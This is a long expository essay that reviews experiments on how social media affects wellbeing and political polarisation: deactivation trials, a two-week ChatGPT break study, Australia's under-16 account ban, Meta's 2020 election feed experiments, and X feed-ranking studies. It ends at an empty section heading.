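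If ten hypothetical one-day trials each found an effect of −0.15 SD and ten trials lasting several weeks each found +0.20 SD, the average would be a negligible 0.025 SD, although no trial found anything close to that. Haidt, Rausch and Thrul are right that such an average would mislead. But they divided the trials after the results were known, and long trials differ from short ones in more than length. The 2020 trial lasted longer than any earlier trial of at least a week, so if the benefit simply grew with time, it should have found one of the largest effects, but it found one of the smallest.

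Small samples add to the disagreement. Estimates from the seven earlier trials that Allcott and colleagues reviewed ranged from 0.02 SD, in a trial with 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in a trial with 140. The average, weighted by precision, was 0.11 SD. Arceneaux and colleagues pooled a set of Facebook trials, including their own, and estimated 0.05 SD.

Reviewers also examine different outcomes. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* covers trials of both full abstinence and reduced use, and reports a decrease in depression symptoms. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) included only trials of complete abstinence and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Both findings can be correct if cutting down relieves some symptoms of depression without making people more satisfied with their lives.

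*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments in which psychologists told young adults to limit themselves to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Among more than 870 participants, the instruction did not improve mental health, but the vast majority of those who received it went over their limit. The experiments are therefore good evidence against giving this advice, though much weaker evidence about what would happen to people who followed it.

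Together, the trials support a gain of perhaps 0.05 to 0.1 SD for adults who give up a major platform for several weeks. They come mostly from a few wealthy countries, which is a gap because trends in young people's happiness vary so much around the world. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* sets out a plan to fill it. After pilots with 894 people in three countries, the researchers intend to test a two-week reduction in social media use with more than 8,000 participants in 23 countries. They will measure wellbeing, knowledge of the news, exposure to hostility online and attitudes towards other groups, and test whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy.

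### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Researchers have begun to use the same method on chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a Stanford-led team recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and offered one group $80 to give up AI assistants for two weeks. The control group received $5.71, or one day's pay at the same rate. Those who stopped felt less lonely and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained after the break ended, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*.

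*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most participants used AI mainly for everyday work. If the result is right, a chatbot can reduce human contact without acting as a friend, perhaps just because people ask it things they would otherwise have asked a colleague. But the researchers chose a sample size that could reliably detect only effects of 0.3 SD or more, five times the effect of leaving Facebook. Trials that are too small for the true effect tend to exaggerate it when they find one, so a larger replication might well find a smaller effect.

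### Leaving alone and leaving together

In every trial so far, people left while their friends stayed. They lost both the feed and contact with those friends, and the two losses may have opposite effects on well-being. If everyone left, their friends would be available elsewhere.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to put a price on the difference, in the study of American students that Haidt and Rausch cite. They put three questions to more than 1,000 students:

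1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else carries on?
2. How much would you need if all the other participating students at your university were also being paid to deactivate?
3. Would you pay, or need to be paid, to have the accounts of all participating students deactivated, including your own?

Students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out a randomly drawn offer. The researchers also promised a mass deactivation at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students. Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok by themselves (an earlier version of the study put this at $59) and $47 to leave Instagram. With fewer friends left on the platform, they wanted $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. They were willing to pay $24 for a deactivation of TikTok that included everyone, and $6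 for one of Instagram.

Someone can demand money to leave a platform and also offer money to be rid of it, because leaving alone is worse than staying, and both are worse than a world without the platform. The average student who used TikTok would pay $24 for it not to exist, so using it leaves them $24 worse off than in a world without TikTok. They would also need $55 to leave while others stayed, so being the only one to leave would make them $79 worse off than in that world. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. For Instagram, the same calculation gives losses of $6 and $53.

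Students who did not use the platforms wanted them gone even more than users did, and 83% of those without TikTok would have paid something to have it gone. When the researchers asked users who wished a platform gone why they still used it, the most common answer was the fear of missing out. As a check, the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, which nobody uses out of fear of being left out. Students valued the map apps however the question was asked.

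The exact sums are less reliable than the pattern. About half the people who started the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did take part put the chance of the mass Instagram deactivation happening at about 45%. The two platforms also ranked differently when users were simply asked whether they would prefer a world without them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that only 33% of TikTok users said they would, although 60% had been willing to pay for a month without it on campus. For Instagram, 57% said they would prefer a world without it, and 46% had been willing to pay. Perhaps some people want a month's break from TikTok but would not want it to disappear for good.

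A preference also doesn't measure health, since a student who isn't depressed may want TikTok gone because it wastes time. But the experiment does give a concrete reason to think that trials on individuals underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving, because participants in those trials missed out on what others were still doing online. For teenagers whose only friends are online, the trials could instead overestimate the benefit, because they would lose those friends if a platform closed. Testing this would require taking a whole group off a platform together.

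### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, to take "reasonable steps" to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Platforms that fail to do so risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch whatever a platform shows to people without an account.

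Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 adolescents shortly before the ban and again about three months after it began. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, most of them through their own accounts. A third of these users had not faced an age check. The most common check only required users to state their age. Some teenagers (15 to 19%) used fake accounts, but hardly any used software to disguise their location.

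To estimate the law's effect, the researchers compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it, who should be alike in most respects except that the law covers only one group. This method, called regression discontinuity, uses only people close to the cut-off, which left 87 participants for the main comparison. The researchers estimated that daily use fell by 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83, too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction. They had planned their sample size to detect a drop of 45 points, but with so few participants near the cut-off, the study could have missed even a drop that large.

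The raw figures are consistent with a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, widening the gap between them from 2 to 20 percentage points. Daily use barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, whom the law also covers. The oldest group had only about 100 participants, so the widening gap is weak evidence of an effect at best.

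Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is running a larger evaluation with Stanford researchers as its lead academic partners. It surveyed a representative sample of more than 4,000 families, then surveyed about 1,000 of them again after three months. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* reports that the share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to verify their age. The share of teenagers using social media at all fell only from 86% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. The account figures are lower than 85% partly because the survey includes children as young as 10 and partly because many children watch without an account.

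The ban also had side effects. The share of children using messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and some moved to platforms that the law does not cover, such as Pinterest. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. But in the survey by Barnes and colleagues, more adolescents reported an increase in their time outdoors than a decrease.

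None of this tests whether life without social media improves teenagers' mental health, because few of them have tried it. Suppose losing an account improved a child's mental health by 0.2 SD, a large effect by the standards of the trials above. The ban removed accounts from about 10% of children, so the average for the whole age group would improve by only 0.02 SD. To detect that reliably, researchers would need to compare two groups of about 39,000 children each. The regulator's follow-up covered about 1,000 families. A finding of no improvement would therefore be almost certain even if Haidt's account were entirely right, so it would not be evidence against his account.

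Partial compliance also makes the ban's effects harder to judge. Haidt argues that teenagers would benefit from leaving social media if their friends left too. When four in five account holders keep their accounts, a child who loses one is in much the same position as the student who quits TikTok while their friends stay on it, and might feel worse. In early data, the ban could then appear to harm the children who obeyed it, even if it would help them once most children obeyed.

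Stricter enforcement could still make the ban a proper test. Barnes and colleagues note that visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30 to 50% after the law required age checks. In June 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he wanted to make the ban as strong as possible (The Next Web, *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, 2026). Barnes and colleagues scheduled their next survey for December 2026, and the regulator's evaluation runs for two years. It would make sense to check how many of the children's friends have left social media before looking at mental health in either study.

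## The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

People who leave Facebook lose both their friends' posts and the software that ranks them, so deactivation trials can't isolate the effect of the recommender system. Three experiments in the autumn of 2020 came closer by keeping people on the platform and changing how it selected or ordered the posts they saw. They were part of the same project as the large deactivation trial before the presidential election. When the results appeared in July 2023, many headline writers took them to mean that algorithms do not polarise people.

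### Who controlled the research

Facebook (2020) announced the project that August as a partnership between its own researchers and independent academics. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could refuse them only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. As in the deactivation trial, the academics had the final say and Meta could not suppress a result. Meta paid for the research, but the academics accepted no money from it.

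The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who spent more than 500 hours following its work. In an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said that the partnership, which he described as "independence by permission", should not be a model for others. The academics had no access to raw data on individual users. They could check the code and watch analyses on a shared screen, but they depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a sign that Meta was withholding information.

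Meta also influenced what the project studied and when its results were published. Some academics wanted to design new ways of running the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta did not agree. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects of the 17 planned papers. Experiments are also the quickest to analyse, so they may have recommended this order for practical reasons. Readers have good reason to trust the numbers in these papers, but Meta's influence gives them less reason to assume that the papers tested the platform's most important features.

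### Three changes to the feed

All three experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, with surveys before and after the election on 3 November. Meta recruited adult American users in the same way as for the deactivation trial. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Meta advertised the study of reshared posts to 14.6 million people, and 1.3% of them agreed to take part. Participants used Facebook much more than average, and the researchers weighted their survey answers to resemble those of users in general.

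In the experiment closest to "switching off the algorithm", Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed. The experiment included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Those who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the change cut use by about a fifth. Some of that time went to competitors, as use of TikTok rose by 36% and of YouTube by 20%.

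On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%. But political content rose by 15%, and content from untrustworthy sources, meaning those with at least two strikes for posting misinformation, rose by 69%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. Affective polarisation, disagreement over policy and political knowledge did not change significantly on either platform. The opposing changes in content make this result harder to interpret. If incivility and misinformation both make people more hostile, the drop in one could have offset the rise in the other.

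In their second experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts (those that users pass on from someone else) from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users. Most of the political news in people's feeds arrives this way, and the share of political news fell by more than half. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 31%. Time on Facebook fell by only about 5%, from 73% to 64% above the average. Polarisation didn't change significantly, but participants knew less about recent news, by 0.07 SD according to Cunningham (2023). Guess attributes this to the removal of reshared content, more of which came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) notes that the loss of knowledge might not extend to all users. The experiment suggests that a blunt measure to stop falsehoods from spreading can also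 leave the public less informed.

The third experiment tested the echo chamber theory, which holds that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how common this was. The median American user got 50% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 15% from the opposite side. About one in five users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Most of this content was not about politics. Political posts and news each made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

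The researchers then had Facebook demote everything from like-minded sources for half of 23,377 participants, as strongly as possible without leaving some feeds nearly empty. Like-minded sources supplied 143 of the 267 posts that an average participant saw each day in the control group, and 92 of 255 in the treatment group. Posts from politically opposed sources rose from 21% to 28% of the feed, and sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference. Uncivil content and misinformation fell slightly, while time on Facebook didn't change significantly.

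None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed significantly, including affective polarisation, belief in false claims and ratings of the candidates. None of the 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as strong partisans or people with little digital literacy, showed an effect either. However, treated participants were more likely than the control group to engage with the like-minded posts they saw. This fits the view of David Lazer, who worked on all four of the project's first papers. He told Fortune (2023) that users look for content that matches their views and that the algorithms make it easier to find.

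### Whether the results show that algorithms do not polarise

Meta's president for global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the papers added to a body of research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarisation. Wagner told Hendrix that no serious researcher claims social media is the only cause, and that Clegg's statement went beyond the findings. The journal *Science*, which published three of the four papers, also objected to Clegg's statement.

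The experiments are precise enough to rule out some effects. For affective polarisation, Cunningham puts the 95% confidence intervals in all three at about 0.03 SD either way. In the American survey series he uses, a rise from about 25 to 50 points equals 1.08 SD, so 0.03 SD is less than 1 point. Nyhan and colleagues give a wider limit of 0.12 SD because it has to hold for all eight of their measures. The least certain measure combined vote choice and candidate ratings. Its estimate was 0.056 SD towards slightly more partisan views, and the plausible range reached 0.111 SD. On Facebook and Instagram in late 2020, a chronological feed did not noticeably reduce affective polarisation within weeks.

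Participants answered the post-election surveys only about six weeks into the experiment on average, by Cunningham's estimate, and most had used Facebook for years before it. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot detect effects that built up earlier. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that the researchers behind a 2026 study of X suspect an algorithm's effects persist after the user switches it off. If so, switching it off is a poor way to measure the effects of having switched it on. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between people who had joined Facebook recently and those who had joined long ago, which is slight evidence against this idea, but they still call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users. They reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and note that increasing it might have a larger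 effect.

The timing probably made any change harder to find. Wagner thinks polarisation is least likely to fall during an election, which fits Gentzkow's suggestion that Facebook adds little in a presidential year. Wagner said the research would ideally have started two Januaries earlier, with some people entering before the campaign and some during it. However, voters weren't completely set in their views. In the deactivation trial, about 20% of the control group reported voting differently from how they had said they would at the start. Settled views may explain why feelings towards the parties stayed the same, but confirming this would require a comparison from a quieter year.

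Spillovers are a larger problem. Participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds, so a person with a chronological feed still saw what those friends had found through the algorithm and decided to post. As in the deactivation trials, any effect of the algorithm on how politicians campaign reached both groups, so comparing the groups could not measure it.

Cunningham guesses that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, mainly because platforms have reached everyone at once for many years. American affective polarisation rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020. If the rise was steady, about 0.4 SD of it came after 2005, when social media was spreading. The largest effect that the experiments don't rule out, 0.03 SD, would only have to be multiplied by 13 to account for all of the rise after 2005.

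The experiments therefore don't rule out a large effect, but they aren't evidence of one. The estimates were close to zero, and the multiplier is a rough guess. Cunningham doubts that social media explains most of the rise in polarisation, because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before the platforms appeared. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries with just as much internet access show no consistent trend. These patterns are better evidence against a dominant role for social media than the three experiments are, though they don't rule out a smaller contribution.

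Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram made its feed far more algorithmic in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok. The 2020 Instagram experiment therefore tested an older type of feed, and nobody can repeat it now.

### Meta's emergency measures

Meta also changed the ordinary feed while the experiments were running. Around the election, it introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that these changes undermine the chronological-feed study because the control group's feed did not use Facebook's usual algorithm.

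They used a separate Meta dataset to count views of links to news outlets that an independent rating service had scored for accuracy. From 3 November, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%, and it stayed lower until early March. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (the same gap as the 69% increase above, but with the chronological feed as the baseline). Some of this protection from misinformation was temporary, but readers could conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally provides it.

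Suppose, for a rough estimate, that the emergency measures lowered the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the study and did not affect the chronological feed. Without the measures, the algorithmic feed's share would have been about 3.4% instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed, at 4.4%, would then have contained 28% more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic one, instead of 69% more. The true correction could be smaller, because the measures covered only part of the study, or larger, because a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden some of their effect.

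The public has only partial knowledge of the measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. For example, Meta demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, but stopped on 30 November and resumed only after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It also demoted publishers with low scores for news quality and later reversed many of those changes. The algorithm in the control group therefore seems to have changed more than once within three months.

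The criticism applies most directly to the findings about what people saw. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so they have no evidence that the usual algorithm would have polarised anyone. But if the emergency feed was calmer than normal, the study compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild alternative and may have missed harm that the normal algorithm causes. The objection applies less to the other two experiments because both of their groups had an algorithmic feed, but their results still describe the platform under emergency settings rather than normal ones.

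Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had cautioned that a different algorithm might give different results. They stood by their overall conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the project's researchers had not discussed them much. *Science* published an editorial alongside the criticism, conceding that the measures might have affected the paper's conclusions, as Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports.

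The argument later widened to Meta's influence over the whole project. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who led one of the project's papers, agree that companies have too much power over data but reject the charge that the academics gave Meta control over how they coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. That omission is hard to defend, because a general caution that other algorithms might behave differently doesn't tell readers that this one had changed halfway through the study.

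The project's newest experiment has the same problem. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months around the election and found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls this good science but points out that the intervention removed very little. It took away about 3 of a Facebook user's 250 posts a day, from a feed that Meta was already cleaning up. Fact-checkers also had to catch a source twice before it counted as untrustworthy, so misleading material they never flagged stayed in both groups' feeds.

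Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all content from these sources. Among the most exposed 2.5%, they supplied about 60% of the political and social content from pages and groups. Of the 231 million American adults with active accounts, 2.5% is almost 6 million people. The experiment found no effect on heavy consumers, the group in which harm would be most plausible, but its estimates for them are less precise. Exposure may have grown since then because Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

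### Recommendations on YouTube

Researchers can avoid depending on a platform by building an imitation of it. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) imitated YouTube in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. People watched videos on a site that looked and worked like YouTube, while the researchers altered the recommendations, in some cases to make them more partisan. They wanted to create the "rabbit holes" that critics accuse YouTube of producing, in which each video leads to a more one-sided one.

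Liu and colleagues manipulated more than 125,000 YouTube recommendations and found that large changes substantially altered what people chose to watch but had limited effects on their opinions about policy. This finding partly answers the concern that Nyhan and colleagues raised about their own design, because the YouTube experiments increased partisan content instead of reducing it.

However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average before answering the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The experiments therefore suggest that one evening of slanted recommendations is unlikely to change someone's politics. Experiments on an artificial site can't test whether an hour a day for several years would, because few people would use such a site for that long.

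Another limitation of the Facebook and YouTube experiments is that none of them isolated political hostility. They changed the order, source or political slant of posts, and the amount of anger in the feed changed only as a side effect. A later experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), targeted hostile posts directly and changed users' feelings towards the other party.

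## Two experiments on the feed of X

Two teams have tested X's feed without asking the company's permission. One used a setting that lets every user switch the algorithmic feed on or off. The other wrote software that moved hostile political posts up or down the feed. Both found political effects. X had no say in what they tested, whereas Meta had some say in 2020.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

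X has two feeds. "For you", the default, is algorithmic. In 2023, "Following" was a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American users in July 2023, nine months after Elon Musk bought the platform and a year before he endorsed Donald Trump. They randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and answer a final survey. In all, 4,965 people answered the survey, and 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

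The study combined two experiments. Random assignment tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for the participants who had been using the chronological feed, about a quarter of the total, and the effect of switching it off for the rest, who had been using the algorithmic feed. Meta's experiment in 2020 had tested only the effect of switching it off.

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
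|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Hold no positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, as Democrats' views hardly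 changed.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, even though this part of the study had three times as many participants as the other. The margin of error rules out a shift back towards liberal views of more than about 0.03 SD, a quarter of the shift in the other direction.

Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The estimates were almost exactly zero, with margins of error below 0.04 SD. Wellbeing did not change either.

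The table also shows that after seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. If the effect kept growing with exposure, the long-term users should have been well to the right of the newcomers, so the shift may level off within weeks. This is weak evidence because people had originally chosen their own feeds, and those who chose the chronological one were slightly older and more often white and college-educated.

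### How followed accounts could make the effect last

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between switching on and switching off by the accounts that people follow. Their explanation has four steps:

1. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. Posts by political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed, against 21.5% of the chronological one, while posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.
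2. Some users follow the accounts they discover this way. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The increase in followed activists consisted entirely of conservative ones.
3. The new accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. The researchers recorded what some participants would have seen there. Conservative accounts supplied 9 percentage points more of the posts for people who had switched the algorithm on.
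4. When users switch the algorithm off, they don't unfollow anyone, so they continue to see the same activists.

The researchers had good data for the first step, with more than 268,000 posts from each type of feed. The data for the later steps came from fewer people. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and only 599 recorded their feeds at the end.

Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the persistence is inferred from two different groups of people. A press release, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), goes further and states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. New follows probably do not fully explain the change in attitudes. The share of people following a conservative account rose by about 4 points, but the share without a positive view of Zelensky rose by about 7. Both figures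 are imprecise, but the posts that the algorithm showed people directly probably mattered as well.

A different explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed are unusual. They may, for example, care more about controlling what they see, and react more strongly when switched to an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the results held, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality. A study that turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people would help settle the matter.

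X's algorithm increased the share of conservative posts by 2.9 points and of liberal posts by only 1.0, but this doesn't show that it favoured conservatives by design. It promoted liberal and conservative activists by similar amounts, and only the conservative ones gained followers, so users' own choices must have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever attracts engagement, which in this setting happened to be conservative content. In another country it might be something else. Huszár and colleagues (2022) found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk owned the company, which also suggests that his preferences are not the only cause.

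### What X's ranking amplifies

Recommender systems can alter more than political slant. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users for an audit of X in February 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and reported it in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post.

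The posts chosen by the algorithm were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. They expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political posts. Readers also reported feeling worse about those opponents after reading them, by 0.17 SD. A language model's labels gave similar results, so the readers' own biases probably don't explain the difference.

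Users wanted to see the algorithm's political posts less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD, although they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same posts by how much each user said they wanted to see them. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same.

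Answers given straight after reading a post don't show that a person's attitudes have changed for good. Audits are limited too, because they use the chronological feed as a neutral baseline even though the algorithm helped to determine whom people follow. This matters more because people keep following those accounts. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) reports that during the 2022 midterm elections, the algorithm's effects on what users saw were small compared with the differences between people who followed left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. But if the algorithm influences whom people follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found, it may have caused part of those differences too. An audit would then underestimate the algorithm's influence and overestimate that of users' own choices.

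### Moving hostile posts up and down

If X's algorithm selects hostile posts, those posts may make people dislike their opponents more. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a browser extension, similar to an ad blocker. *Science* published the final version in November 2025.

Whenever a participant opened the "For you" feed, the extension intercepted the posts that X sent, in batches of about 35, before they appeared on the screen. A small model picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5, a language model made by OpenAI, then checked each of these for eight attitudes:

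- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- refusal to have contact with the other side
- rejection of facts that favour the other side

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Before the experiment began, 10.6% of the posts in participants' feeds were hostile, or about a third of all political posts.

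The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with normal feeds, the researchers moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week, which cut the number that group saw by 91%, though participants could still scroll down to them. For another group, the researchers added hostile posts near the top, taken from the feeds of participants with the same political leaning, and this group saw 23% more. Each group had its own control group, whose posts went through the same software but stayed in their original order. Three-quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

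A day after the experiment ended, participants rated the other party's supporters on the feeling thermometer. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be as low as 0.15 degrees or as high as 4.06, but it is unlikely that both groups moved in the expected directions by chance.

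However, the two changes differed greatly in size. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile. One group therefore saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the other only about 4 more, yet their feelings changed by similar amounts. The inserted posts may have had more impact because the software chose them from among the most hostile available, or one of the effects may be much smaller than estimated. Either way, these figures are a poor basis for calculating a standard effect per post.

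Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones, so the experiment does not show that hostility is especially profitable. The early version of the paper found no significant change in how much people used X. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which is based on the final version, reports a slight drop in time spent on X and in likes among people with less hostile feeds.

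### Comparing one week with three years

Piccardi and colleagues compare their result with about three years of change in American affective polarisation, and most news coverage repeated the comparison. If feelings towards the other party cool by around 0.7 degrees a year, a change of 2.11 degrees takes about three years. Converted the same way, the confidence interval runs from about two months to nearly six years.

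The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the experiment didn't test whether X's feed caused three years' worth of polarisation. It also didn't show that a week of gentler posts undoes three years of change, because the national trend has lasted for decades and the researchers measured the effect only one day after the experiment ended. Participants reported less anger and sadness while using the altered feed, but this difference was no longer significant by the final survey. The change in their feelings towards the other party could fade as well.

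Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts for a week closed about 2 degrees, or 4%, of the 50-degree gap between how Americans rate their own party and the other one. The effect can't simply add up from week to week, because at 2 degrees a week a person would go from one end of the thermometer to the other in less than a year.

In a longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time for 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. They tested five alternative ways of ranking posts. For example, one promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added stories from reliable news sources with varied political leanings.

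Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, about as much as it usually widens in two and a half years. This was partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party, so their ratings of the other party rose by less than 1.5 points. The two alternatives described above each reduced the index by a little over 0.04 SD, while the other three had no significant effect on their own.

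The final survey took place in January, at least three months after the changes began for most participants. An effect of this kind can therefore last beyond the first few weeks while the feed stays altered. The effect was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after one week, which is evidence against it building up over time. However, the two experiments changed different things, and the longer one could alter feeds only on computers, not on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The longer experiment also can't show what happens once the feed returns to normal.

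Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their wellbeing, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more per day on X. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarisation if a platform changed the feed for everyone, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to post differently.

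### Why X gave effects where Meta's platforms gave none

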